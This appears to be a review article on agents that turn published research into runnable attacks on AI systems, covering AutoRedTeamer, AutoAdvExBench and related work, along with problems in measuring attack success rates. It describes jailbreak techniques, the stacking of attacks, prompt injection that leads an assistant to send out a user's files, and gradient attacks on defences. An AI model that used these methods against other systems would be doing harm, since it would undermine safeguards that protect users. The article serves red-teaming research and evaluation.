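# AI agents that read the research literature to build new attacks on AI systems

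## What these agents do, and how attacks on AI systems are measured

A literature-mining attack agent is an AI agent that uses published papers or their code to produce runnable attacks on AI systems. The agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine and a programming environment. It mostly targets other language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse requests for harmful help, and for several years researchers have published techniques for getting past the refusals. Most of this research is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, either with its owner's consent or for research.

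Suppose a paper describes an obfuscation attack, which disguises the wording of a forbidden request so that the model answers where it would normally refuse. The agent reads the paper and any released code, then writes a program that carries out the attack. For each request in a test list, the program disguises the wording, sends the result to the target model (the model under attack) and records whether the model answered when it should have refused. People can run the program without reading the paper. If the agent already has a program for another class of attack, such as wrapping requests in a fictional narrative, it can also write a third program that combines the two attacks, and the combination may not appear in any paper.

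Engineers used to do this by hand. To add a new attack to a test suite, someone had to understand the paper, adapt the method to the suite's software and check the results against the published ones. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the usual delay at weeks or months after publication. A model could therefore pass a suite that lacked the attacks most likely to work on it. Their system turns an attack paper into working code in about half an hour.

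The systems built since 2025 mostly follow some version of the same five steps:

1. Find papers. The agent searches for recent work on attacks and picks out what looks new and effective.
2. Extract the technique. Copying a prompt out of an appendix is rarely enough, because many attacks are search procedures and the printed prompt is just one thing the search turned up. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Skill*, have their system recover the mechanism, the conditions under which it applies, the order of operations and the rule for stopping.
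3. Write code. The agent turns the description into a program with a standard interface, so that the same software can run every attack.
4. Test it. The program attacks a target model on a set of test requests, and the agent repairs or drops attacks that fail.
5. Store or combine. Working attacks go into an attack library, the stock that the agent can later choose from, join together and add to.

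Few systems automate every step. Zhou, Wu and colleagues built the first agent that both searched for papers and coded the attacks in them (*AutoRedTeamer*, 2025). In several later projects, researchers still chose the papers themselves and automated the remaining steps.

The attacks these agents produce fall into three levels of novelty. At the lowest level, the agent reproduces a published attack by turning the paper's description into a working program. The next level is recombination, in which the agent combines parts of published attacks into one that nobody had published. At the highest level, the attack uses a new principle, which means it exploits a weakness no earlier attack had used.

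In practice, the lines between revising, combining and inventing attacks are less clear. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) converted 47 published methods into programs and let an agent revise them, combine them or write new ones. One of the 47, an obfuscation attack, succeeded in 0.5% of cases on average. The agent kept the obfuscation, adapted it to each request and placed it inside a story, and the average rose to 60.5%. Ma and colleagues classify this as revision of a single attack, but story framing is an old published technique, so the new version looks much more like recombination.

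Claims at the top level need the most care. RedDarwin and the system in *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) both have a mode called "discovery", in which the agent writes a new attack instead of editing or merging old ones. Such an attack may not rest on a new principle. One strategy that *JailbreakSkill* presents as novel recasts a request as an unfinished document for the model to complete, but the system's starting library of 16 attacks already included one based on completing code and another based on filling in tables.

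### Kinds of attack and kinds of attacker

Most of the attacks in this literature are jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer a request that its safety training should have made it refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content a model reads, such as a web page or file, that diverts the model from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. For example, an outsider might plant text in an email that gets an AI assistant to send the user's private files to a stranger.

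The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes many such weaknesses to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. It calls instructions planted in outside content "indirect prompt injection" and uses "prompt injection" more broadly, so that a prompt injection can include a jailbreak. Papers differ in how broadly they use the term.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. Black-box attackers see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box attackers can also read its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients (which show how a small change to the input would shift the output). Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see only the finished text from an intermediate group who also get the model's scores for each possible next word or word fragment.

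An attacker's method depends largely on how much access they have to the model. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) contrasts two automated approaches. An attacker with access to the model's internals can search mathematically for a string of characters, usually gibberish to a human reader, that makes the model unlikely to refuse a request it is added to. An attacker without that access can use a second language model to write a prompt, read the reply and revise the prompt. The makers of the leading commercial models keep their weights secret, so outsiders can test those models only with black-box methods like the second.

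An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. NIST treats this as a case of white-box attack, but an adaptive attack need not be white-box, since an attacker who sees only text may well have read the paper describing the defence.

Nasr and colleagues showed that attacks can succeed far more often when they are adapted to the defence. They chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success near zero. Against most of the 12, the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time, and the team checked the successful ones by hand to make sure they had not just exploited flaws in the scoring. Two of the defences make the user's real instructions more prominent, either by putting special markers around trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content.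 A standard fixed set of prompt injections had a success rate as low as 1% against these two, while an automated search that adapted to the defence got above 95% on both.

A literature-mining agent that reproduces last year's attacks gives a defender a larger fixed set of attacks to test against, and those defences had already passed that kind of test. To mount an adaptive attack, the agent would also have to read the defence paper and work out what to change in the attack.

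### The attack success rate

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate, or ASR: the share of test cases on which the judge counts the attack as successful. The judge is the model or program that makes that decision. For $N$ test cases, Zhou and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Judge}(\mathrm{LLM}(p'_i))$$

where $p'_i$ is the $i$-th test request after the attack has altered it, $\mathrm{LLM}(p'_i)$ is the target model's answer, and the judge returns 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not.

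Take an attack that succeeds in 180 of 240 cases. The ASR is 180/240, or 75%. A different sample of 240 requests would have given a slightly different number, and the standard error estimates by how much:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{240}} \approx 0.028$$

An attack success rate (ASR) of 75% on 240 cases has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, which puts the 95% range at roughly 69.5% to 80.5%. If a second attack scores 70% on a separate set of 240 cases, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Smaller tests are less precise. RedDarwin's headline results come from 50 requests, and an ASR of 80% on 50 requests has a standard error of almost 6 points.

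The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 240 cases are 48 requests, each put to five models, a request that is easy for one model is probably easy for the others, so the true uncertainty is larger. The standard error doesn't account for the judge's mistakes either.

For an attack on an agent, the judge can sometimes be a fixed program. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) ran each candidate attack in an isolated computing environment and scored the outcome with a rule-based checker. Whether a piece of writing amounts to harmful help is much less clear-cut, so the judge for jailbreaks is usually a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model instructed to grade.

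### Why rates from different papers do not compare

An attack with a 90% attack success rate (ASR) in one paper isn't necessarily better than an attack with a 60% ASR in another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways such comparisons go wrong. A difference in the number of tries allowed is probably the easiest to overlook.

Their main example is a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an established one 31% on the same model. The new method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established method generated only one. An attack with a 1% chance of working on a single try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so most of the gap could come from the extra tries alone. Wen and colleagues also count a request as solved if any attempt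 within the budget succeeds. This is a reasonable measure because real attackers do try again, but it can't be compared with a single-try success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested an older Meta model without any attack. They gave it each unaltered request 50 times, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, under a similar but not identical judge.

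Success rates don't always rise that fast with repeated attempts. The security firm Gray Swan tested prompt injections on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, and they succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*). If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed over 99% of the time. Some cases must be much harder than others, so no formula can reliably convert a one-attempt rate into a hundred-attempt rate.

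The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked judges against human majority votes on 596 model answers. Three general language models acting as judges were usually right when they called an answer harmful, but one caught only 6% of the harmful answers while another caught 65%. One judge would therefore report roughly ten times as many successful attacks as another on the same answers.

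Even a judge with steady overall accuracy can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models both give way half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If it catches 90% of successes on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of failures, the reported ASR is 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, the reported ASR is 46%. The two models are equally safe, and the published table would show a gap of 14 points.

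Attacks can exploit a judge's mistakes without anyone intending it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Leo Schwinn and colleagues collected 6,642 human labels and found that four automated judges often did little better than chance. In one of their comparisons, the attack with the highest raw attack success rate (ASR) worked by sampling very many answers, which gives the judge many opportunities to err. That attack came last after the team multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision (the share of its positive verdicts that humans agreed with). However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the near-chance result mostly leaves out obvious refusals, which any judge gets right.

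Then there are the test requests. The earlier study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that some were harmless, including one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers has done nothing wrong, yet the answer raises the ASR. (The 83% from plain repetition came from the same 160 requests, so it is probably too high as a measure of harm as well.)

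Attack success rates also depend on the target model and the setting in which it runs. VentureBeat compared figures that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The wording of the attacker's instructions matters too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,500 simulated attacks with the attacking model and method held fixed. Success was higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they defined it.

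All of this makes it hard to tell whether an agent has reproduced a paper correctly, since the obvious check is to compare its ASR with the published one. Wu and colleagues made this comparison for six methods. The reproductions averaged 72.65% and the source papers 72.86%, but individual results ranged from 34 points below the published figure to 37.5 points above it. The averages are close because these large differences cancelled out, so they are poor evidence that any one of the six programs does what its paper described.

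## March 2025: the first agent that searched for papers and coded the attacks in them

By early 2025, several systems could find jailbreaks without a person writing each prompt, but none could turn a method from a research paper into a working program. In March 2025, Zhou and colleagues released AutoRedTeamer, which they built to do this. Its design is easiest to understand by comparison with the five systems it tried to improve on.

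PAIR, the simplest of the five, consists of two language models and a judge (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*). The attacker model writes a prompt for the target model, and if the judge rates the target's answer as a failure, the attacker receives the exchange and tries again. PAIR searches over wordings of one request, and the attacker always works from one of three fixed sets of instructions, built around logical appeal, appeal to authority and role play. A person would have to write a fourth set to add a new technique. In its standard setting, PAIR uses at most 90 queries per request, while a well-known white-box method needed about 256,000.

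TAP, also from 2023, does the same kind of search as a tree, in which an attacker model explores several lines of rewording and prunes the weak ones, but it too searches only over wordings. Rainbow Teaming (2024) searches over a grid of risk categories and attack styles, using a language model to mutate prompts until each cell holds a strong one. People fixed the list of styles in advance, so the grid had no cell for a technique that wasn't on the list. WildTeaming (2024) brought in outside attacks by collecting jailbreaks that people had used in the wild. According to Zhou and colleagues, though, it covered only prompt designs, which leaves out any attack that requires code.

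The closest earlier system, AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), keeps a log of its own attempts. When one prompt scores higher than another, a language model compares the two and writes down what seems to have made the difference, with a name, a short definition and an example. These notes form a library of strategies, which the system searches for whatever helped the last time a target replied in a similar way.

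Liu and colleagues also gave AutoDAN-Turbo seven techniques from published papers, which raised its success rate by between 0.6 and 8.1 percentage points, depending on the models and on when the techniques were added. It could use outside methods, but someone first had to find the papers and rewrite each technique in the library's format. The attacker model then received the technique as a description in its prompt. A description is probably good enough for role play or persuasion. It is less suited to one of the seven techniques, which hides words in ASCII art (pictures made of keyboard characters), because a language model has to improvise pictures that a program could draw exactly.

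### From a search query to a working program

AutoRedTeamer has two halves. One builds a library of attacks from the literature and the other uses the library against a target. The first half works like this:

1. **Search.** The agent starts from the papers behind the attacks it already has. It queries Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers, for jailbreak research from the past year, and gets back metadata and abstracts.
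2. **Score.** It gives each paper a single score that reflects how novel the method is, how different it is from the attacks in the library, and how well it reportedly worked on models like the target. Papers above a threshold go through.
3. **Propose.** Some proposals implement a published attack directly, provided it can run with black-box access. Others take the main ideas of several papers and recombine them. Every proposal fills in the same form: the weakness it exploits, why it should work, how to build it and how to test it.
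4. **Code.** A language model writes each attack as a Python class with a standard interface. The class takes in a request and returns an altered one.
5. **Validate.** The agent runs the attack on a subset of HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. If the attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent fixes or redesigns it. If it passes, it joins the library.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the attack code, and Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, did everything else. Every attack takes text and returns text, so the agent can pass the output of one attack into another.

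Zhou and colleagues refer to analysing papers, but the retrieval step they describe fetches only metadata and abstracts, and they mention no step that fetches the full text. Abstracts give an agent little detail to work from when it codes an attack. For some attacks that hardly matters. One method the agent implemented rewrites requests in the past tense, and anyone who has read the original paper's title could try to code it. A method that depends on a particular search procedure or stopping rule would be much harder to recover from 200 words.

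The library started with four attacks made by people: PAIR, the ASCII-art attack ArtPrompt, a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and a single prompt by Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker. The agent added eight attacks according to the preprint's main text, but the appendix describes thirteen.

Most of the thirteen attacks were old. They included the past-tense attack, one that shows the model examples of compliance, and a group of simple rewrites that Zhou and colleagues trace to Rainbow Teaming. With the rewrites, the agent was reproducing a list that people had already drawn up. Two of them, role play and authority manipulation, appear as attack styles in *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor to Rainbow Teaming, and Liu and colleagues list two others, emotional manipulation and wordplay, among Rainbow Teaming's eight strategies.

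Zhou and colleagues call two of the attacks novel, but both seem to be recombinations or variations of existing attacks rather than new principles. One hides the request in an encoded puzzle and resembles ArtPrompt, which was in the library from the start. The other puts the request in obscure cultural references and is close to another attack on the agent's own list, which moves the request into a historical setting. By itself, the cultural attack succeeded on 48% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, compared with 40% for ArtPrompt and 63% for the Pliny prompt.

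The preprint includes the full program for the cultural attack, about 600 lines long. The program is supposed to pick a historical culture and a literary style, write three nested layers of references, and check that the layers fit together. But it calls four functions that it never defines, including all three that should prepare the instructions for the layers. Unless those functions were in another file, the layered method can't have run, and the 48% came from one of the much simpler fallbacks later in the program. The validation step would not have revealed this, because it tests whether an attack gets past the target often enough, not whether the code follows the proposal.

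The validation may also have been small. Zhou and colleagues count 82 model calls for the entire stage of adding attacks, or about ten for each of eight attacks. Either the subset of HarmBench was tiny or the count is incomplete. If each attack was tested on ten requests, one with a true success rate of 20% would still have reached 30% about a third of the time.

### Choosing which attacks to stack

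In the second half of the system, the agent works on one request at a time. It picks an attack from the library, applies it to the request and sends the result to the target. If the target refuses, the agent picks another attack and applies it on top of the first.

The agent chooses attacks using a memory that stores each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses, along with which sequences of attacks have worked. The memory also stores earlier requests and what the agent tried on them, so that the agent can look up similar cases. Its instructions are to favour attacks it has tried fewer than ten times, which stops it from settling too early on whatever worked first.

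On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the full system succeeded on 69% of requests, compared with 43% without the memory and 12% when it chose attacks at random. Stacking attacks at random worked much less well than using PAIR alone (53%) or the Pliny prompt alone (37%), presumably because some attacks interfere with each other. For example, the target may no longer be able to read a request that has been disguised twice.

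The memory also complicates the measurement because it starts empty and fills up during the test. Zhou and colleagues show that the agent chose quite different attacks for the last tenth of the requests than for the first, so later requests benefited from earlier ones. The final score therefore depends partly on the length of the test and the order of the requests, and the 240 results aren't fully independent.

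### The HarmBench results

Zhou and colleagues ran the system on 240 HarmBench requests against four models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The models date from 2023 or 2024 and are long out of date, so the results are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence about models in use now. The table gives the attack success rate, with the number of model calls per request in brackets. The last column gives the number of calls each method needed beforehand to build up its attacks.

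| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% (26) | 53% (27) | 81% (25) | 4% (25) | – |
| TAP | 60% (762) | 66% (683) | 88% (632) | 5% (723) | – |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% (4) | 16% (4) | 71% (4) | 0% (4) | 6,000 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% (8) | 76% (6) | 96% (3) | 2% (258) | 60,000 |
| Pliny prompt alone | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% | – |
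| AutoRedTeamer | 82% (14) | 69% (16) | 96% (9) | 28% (12) | 82 |

The agent had a lower success rate than AutoDAN-Turbo on GPT-4o (69% to 76%) and tied with it on Mixtral, although according to a caption in the preprint it had a higher success rate at a lower cost on all four models. With 240 requests, the gap on GPT-4o is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance. The agent's 15-point lead on Llama is nearly four standard errors, so it is much less likely to be chance.

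AutoRedTeamer reached a 28% attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the automated methods from 2023 and 2024 almost always failed. Zhou and colleagues describe AutoRedTeamer as the only method to get a nontrivial rate on this model, but their own table shows the Pliny prompt at 14%. That prompt is a single fixed piece of text, written by a person and included in AutoRedTeamer's starting library.

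AutoDAN-Turbo used fewer calls per request than AutoRedTeamer on three of the four targets, but only after a warm-up of 60,000 calls. On GPT-4o it saved ten calls per request, so it would have needed about 6,000 requests to make up for the warm-up. For a test of 240 requests, AutoRedTeamer used fewer calls in total.

Zhou and colleagues kept the preprint's two main figures when they published the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They reported a success rate 20% higher than existing approaches on Llama 3.1 70B, and 46% less computation. The 46% matches the gap between AutoRedTeamer's 14 calls per request and PAIR's 26. It can't be a saving in time, because AutoRedTeamer took 4 hours and 25 minutes on the Llama test and PAIR took 1 hour and 36 minutes.

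AutoRedTeamer can also write its own test requests when given only the name of a risk, such as hate speech. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 314 risk categories and compared the results with AIR-Bench, a set of requests that people had curated for the same categories. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the agent's requests succeeded 90% of the time and the AIR-Bench requests 21%. The comparison favors the agent because it could revise its requests over up to 20 rounds in response to the target's answers, while the AIR-Bench requests were fixed.

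### What the reading was worth

A system that beats its rivals might owe that to the papers it found, or to its memory, or to the strong human attacks it began with. Zhou and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on this. On Llama 3.1 70B they compared three versions of the library:

| Attack library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Four human attacks only | 75% |
| Agent-proposed attacks only | 78% |
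| Both | 82% |

The text next to these results gives the last figure as 86%. The main results table and the defence tests both have 82% for the same system on the same model, so 86% is probably a slip. It would be a consequential one. Assuming that each version faced all 240 requests, the standard error of the difference between the human library and the full one is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{240} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{240}} \approx 0.037$$

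The seven-point gain is then about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off for statistical significance. With 86%, the gain would have been about three standard errors, and the case for the agent's contribution would look strong. The three-point gap between the human library and the agent's is less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

These calculations treat the three runs as separate samples, but the runs presumably used the same requests, so a request-by-request comparison might have detected a smaller difference. However, Zhou and colleagues report only one run of each version, and their numbers vary by about this much for other reasons. For example, ArtPrompt's success rate on Llama 3.1 70B is 32% in one table and 40% in another.

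The agent's library seems to have been about as good as the human one, which consisted of four attacks made by experts. That was a real achievement for early 2025, because a model had assembled its library without a person writing any of the code. There is weaker evidence that adding the agent's attacks to the human ones helped.

Another result makes the seven points harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues took the ten best combinations from the agent's memory and tested each one separately as a fixed recipe. The winner was the Pliny prompt combined with ArtPrompt, at 83%. Both of those were in the starting library. A fixed pair of human attacks thus did as well as the complete system, with all of its agent-written additions. (It was the best of ten, so its score is probably a little flattering.)

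The human-only version had the same pair available but scored only 75%, so it must have failed to use the pair on some requests where the pair would have worked. Part of the gap between 75% and 82% may therefore come from how well the agent chose attacks rather than from what the library contained. The memory experiment is consistent with this. Removing the memory lowered the score on GPT-4o by 26 points, nearly four times the drop on Llama from removing every agent-proposed attack. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the targets differ, but it would be surprising if reading were the bigger factor.

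### The missing control

None of this isolates the effect of reading papers. "Agent-proposed" covers everything the agent added, and a language model in 2025 could have come up with much of that without reading papers. Role play, emotional appeals, technical jargon and unusual dialects were common online by then, and so were in the training data of the models that ran the agent.

Zhou and colleagues didn't run a control agent with the same models, interface and 30% threshold but no search engine, which would have proposed attacks and coded them without reading papers. If its library had also scored about 78%, the literature search would have contributed nothing measurable, whereas a score of 60% would have meant that the search helped. This control would have been easy to run, since it only requires leaving out the first two steps.

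The size of the library is also a confounder. The full version had at least twelve attacks to combine, compared with four in the human version, so it could try more combinations on a request the model kept refusing, even if the extra attacks were mediocre. Giving the agent eight more human attacks and checking whether the score rises just as much could separate size from quality. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues later started an agent from existing attack code in *Claudini*. That set-up makes it easier to test what the earlier methods contribute by removing them.

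Zhou and colleagues don't report how many papers the agent retrieved, how many it passed over, or how many proposals failed validation. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the scoring step picked out good papers. It may have favoured the wrong ones, because it rewards high reported success rates, which depend heavily on the judge each paper used and the number of tries it allowed.

The 30% threshold could exclude attacks that work well in combination. Zhou and colleagues observe that most of the combinations the agent tended to reuse included rewrites that were weak by themselves. Such a rewrite could easily fail when tested alone, and the agent would then redesign it or leave it out. The system learned which attacks work well together only after it had decided which ones to keep. Some later systems make more use of failures. JailbreakSkill, from 2026, expands its library partly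 from attacks that didn't work.

The agent validated its attacks on part of HarmBench, and Zhou and colleagues then scored the system on HarmBench. If the two sets of requests overlapped, the system was tested partly on requests it had already used. Any overlap probably had little effect on the scores, since the attacks are general rewrites and aren't fitted to one request, but a held-out set of requests would have settled the question. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system might overfit to a particular model or evaluation, and that its findings might not carry over.

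In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested AutoRedTeamer against three published defences on Llama 3.1 70B. Its success rate fell from 82% to 74% against the weakest defence and to 39% against the strongest, RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt. RPO reduced PAIR's success rate from 60% to 7%. Zhou and colleagues call AutoRedTeamer's attack adaptive, which is true in the loose sense that the agent could try different combinations on the defended model and keep those that worked. But they describe no step in which the agent learned how a defence works. It searched for papers about attacks, and it used the same library against RPO that it would have used on an undefended model.

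## March 2025: agents given a defence paper rarely broke the defence

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich released *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) in the same month that AutoRedTeamer appeared. They gave an agent a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and told the agent to write a program that would defeat the defence. Security experts do this by hand when they check whether a published defence works. The defences protected image classifiers, not language models, because researchers had published so many of that kind.

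### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. If $f$ is the classifier and $x$ is a picture whose correct category is $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

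The second condition means that the attacker may not change any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. For colour photographs, Carlini and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 8/255. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift each one by at most 8, which a person would hardly notice.

Most defences train the classifier on adversarial examples (adversarial training), add a detector that rejects altered pictures, or try to clean the picture before classifying it. Later analysis has shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences are ineffective. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call small image changes a "toy" problem and say progress on it has been slow, partly because researchers did not test their defences rigorously.

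A program can check whether an attack worked. It confirms that the altered pictures stay within the limit, then measures the share that the defended classifier still gets right, called the robust accuracy. Nobody has to decide whether an answer was harmful, so the judge errors that distort jailbreak results don't arise. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 pictures per defence and counted a defence as broken if its robust accuracy fell below half of its accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

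### From 612,495 papers to 51 programs

To find defences, the team started with nearly every paper posted to the preprint server arXiv in ten years and narrowed the collection in steps:

| Papers left | How the team got there |
|---|---|
| 612,495 | Downloaded the papers |
| Just over 10,000 | Used a simple statistical filter to find papers on attacking and defending machine-learning models |
| 1,652 | Had GPT-4o pick out possible defences against adversarial examples |
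| 211 | Dropped papers with no link to code, then chose clearly different defences by hand |
| 46 | Kept the papers whose code they could get to run |

The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, since some papers propose several defences and others have code from both the original authors and third parties. The team added 24 implementations from a self-study course that Google published in 2020. These are defences from the literature, rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible. Carlini and colleagues compare them to "capture the flag" puzzles, which people use to practise computer security.

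The drop from 1,652 to 211 is hard to interpret because it includes papers without code, papers that weren't really about defences, and near-duplicates that the team left out on purpose. The drop from 211 to 46 is more informative because all 211 papers had public code. Experts in the field got the code to run for only 22% of them, despite spending a few hours on each failure. The usual causes were outdated software libraries and missing instructions for installing the code or training the model. Carlini and colleagues stress that these failures don't make the papers wrong.

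This is a serious obstacle for an agent that mines the literature, because it may find and understand a relevant paper and still have nothing to test an attack on. The 22% reflects what people could get working in a few hours, though, and an agent that can spend days repairing old software might get many more working. The 46 remaining defences were also easier in one respect, because somebody had already got them working before any agent received them.

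### An agent in four stages

The team first tried simpler set-ups. They gave three models the paper and source code for each defence and told them to write an attack. None of the attacks worked, even with eight attempts per defence. When the models could run their code and fix errors over 30 rounds, they broke three defences at most. General-purpose coding agents did not do much better.

Carlini and colleagues then built an agent for this task alone. It could read and write files, run code and check whether it had finished a step, and it worked through the four stages that a human attacker would normally follow:

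1. **Forward pass.** The agent rewrites the defence as a function that takes a picture as an array of numbers and returns a probability for each category. Doing so confirms that it can run the defence properly.
2. **Differentiable version.** The agent makes it possible to compute gradients through the whole function. Many defences include a step that blocks gradients, such as rounding pixel values, and the agent has to find a usable substitute.
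3. **One-step attack.** The agent runs the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the classifier's error $L$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

4. **Repeated attack.** The agent takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the picture back within the limit after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), and its output is the final attack.

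FGSM is a weak attack, and the agent runs it mainly to check whether the gradients are useful, because a defence can have gradients that don't help an attacker. Researchers call these obfuscated gradients, and they are a common reason defences look stronger than they are.

The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each model got through each stage.

| Stage completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
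|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable version | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| One-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Repeated attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five on real code, failed on 40 defences. In half of those cases it never completed the forward pass. Many defences alter the image with ordinary Python code, which the agent struggled to convert into array operations. With some randomised defences, the agent wrote a correct version but didn't recognise it as correct, because the outputs never matched exactly.

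The agent failed on nine more defences at the gradient stage and another nine at the one-step attack. In one case it got round a step that blocked gradients by inventing a gradient, the sum of the input pixels. The code ran, but the invented gradient pointed in a useless direction. The last two failures came at the repeated attack, where the agent never correctly identified a fix for obfuscated gradients.

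No model broke any of the 16 implementations, out of 51, that used version 1 of TensorFlow, an old release of Google's machine-learning library. The models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score would be 11 out of 35, or 31%.

### Teaching versions and real code

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions (75%) but only 13% of the real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the teaching versions (54%) and 11 of the real ones (21%). The 13% is slightly uncertain because Carlini and colleagues give the count as six of 51, which is nearer 12%, but as nine in one caption. Six is probably right, since the stage-by-stage results also give that number.

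Carlini and colleagues point out that the model that was better at exercises was worse at real code. With so few defences, this reversal could be due to chance. The two models differ by about 1.5 standard errors on the exercises and 1.3 on the real code. The gap between exercises and real code is much less likely to be due to chance, at more than six standard errors for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Messy code probably explains much of that gap, but another reason is that some of the real defences partly work, whereas an exercise presumably has a solution. At least four of the 51 use adversarial training, which weakens attacks without stopping them. The best attacks by human experts still leave these four classifiers with more than half of their normal accuracy, so no known attack would count as breaking them, and a perfect score on the real code may be impossible. The agents cut the classifiers' accuracy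 from 85–89% to 57–62%, which is fairly close to what experts manage, but got no credit for it.

Models that reason at length before acting generally did worse. The success rate also fell when Carlini and colleagues had o3-mini review Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work after every five actions and offer advice. They suspect that reasoning models need a differently designed agent. Together, all the models and set-ups broke 14 of the 51 real defences.

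### Adding the attack paper made little difference

Other researchers had already broken some of these defences and published the attacks, so a model's training data might have included them. To check whether such contamination affected the results, Carlini and colleagues added the published attack paper to the model's input. The success rate did not improve significantly.

This result is a problem for the idea of an attack agent that mines the literature. The model already had a paper describing an attack on the defence it faced, so it didn't need to search for one or judge its quality. The AutoRedTeamer experiments did not include this comparison.

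Carlini and colleagues mention the result in a couple of sentences. They don't report which model they used, how many defences had a published attack, or how many the agent broke with and without the attack paper. The result rules out a dramatic benefit from the paper, but the test could easily have missed a moderate, useful one. Suppose it covered all 51 defences and the agent broke 11 without the paper. In a simple comparison of the two rates, the agent would have had to break about 20 with the paper for the difference to be statistically significant. Only some of the defences had published attacks, so the real test was probably smaller and less sensitive than that.

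Carlini and colleagues conclude that the models were not yet capable enough to make full use of the information. That is plausible for models from 2024 and early 2025, but it doesn't explain where the difficulty lay. The same models did well on the teaching versions, so they could carry out standard attacks when the code was clean.

A more specific explanation is that the agent got stuck before the attack paper could help. An attack paper might explain which part of a defence hides the gradients and how to get around it, but it won't explain how to call a function in a discontinued version of TensorFlow. In early experiments, Carlini and colleagues found that giving the model the defence paper didn't help either, and sometimes made it do worse. They offer the same explanation, that the model failed too early for a description of the defence to be useful.

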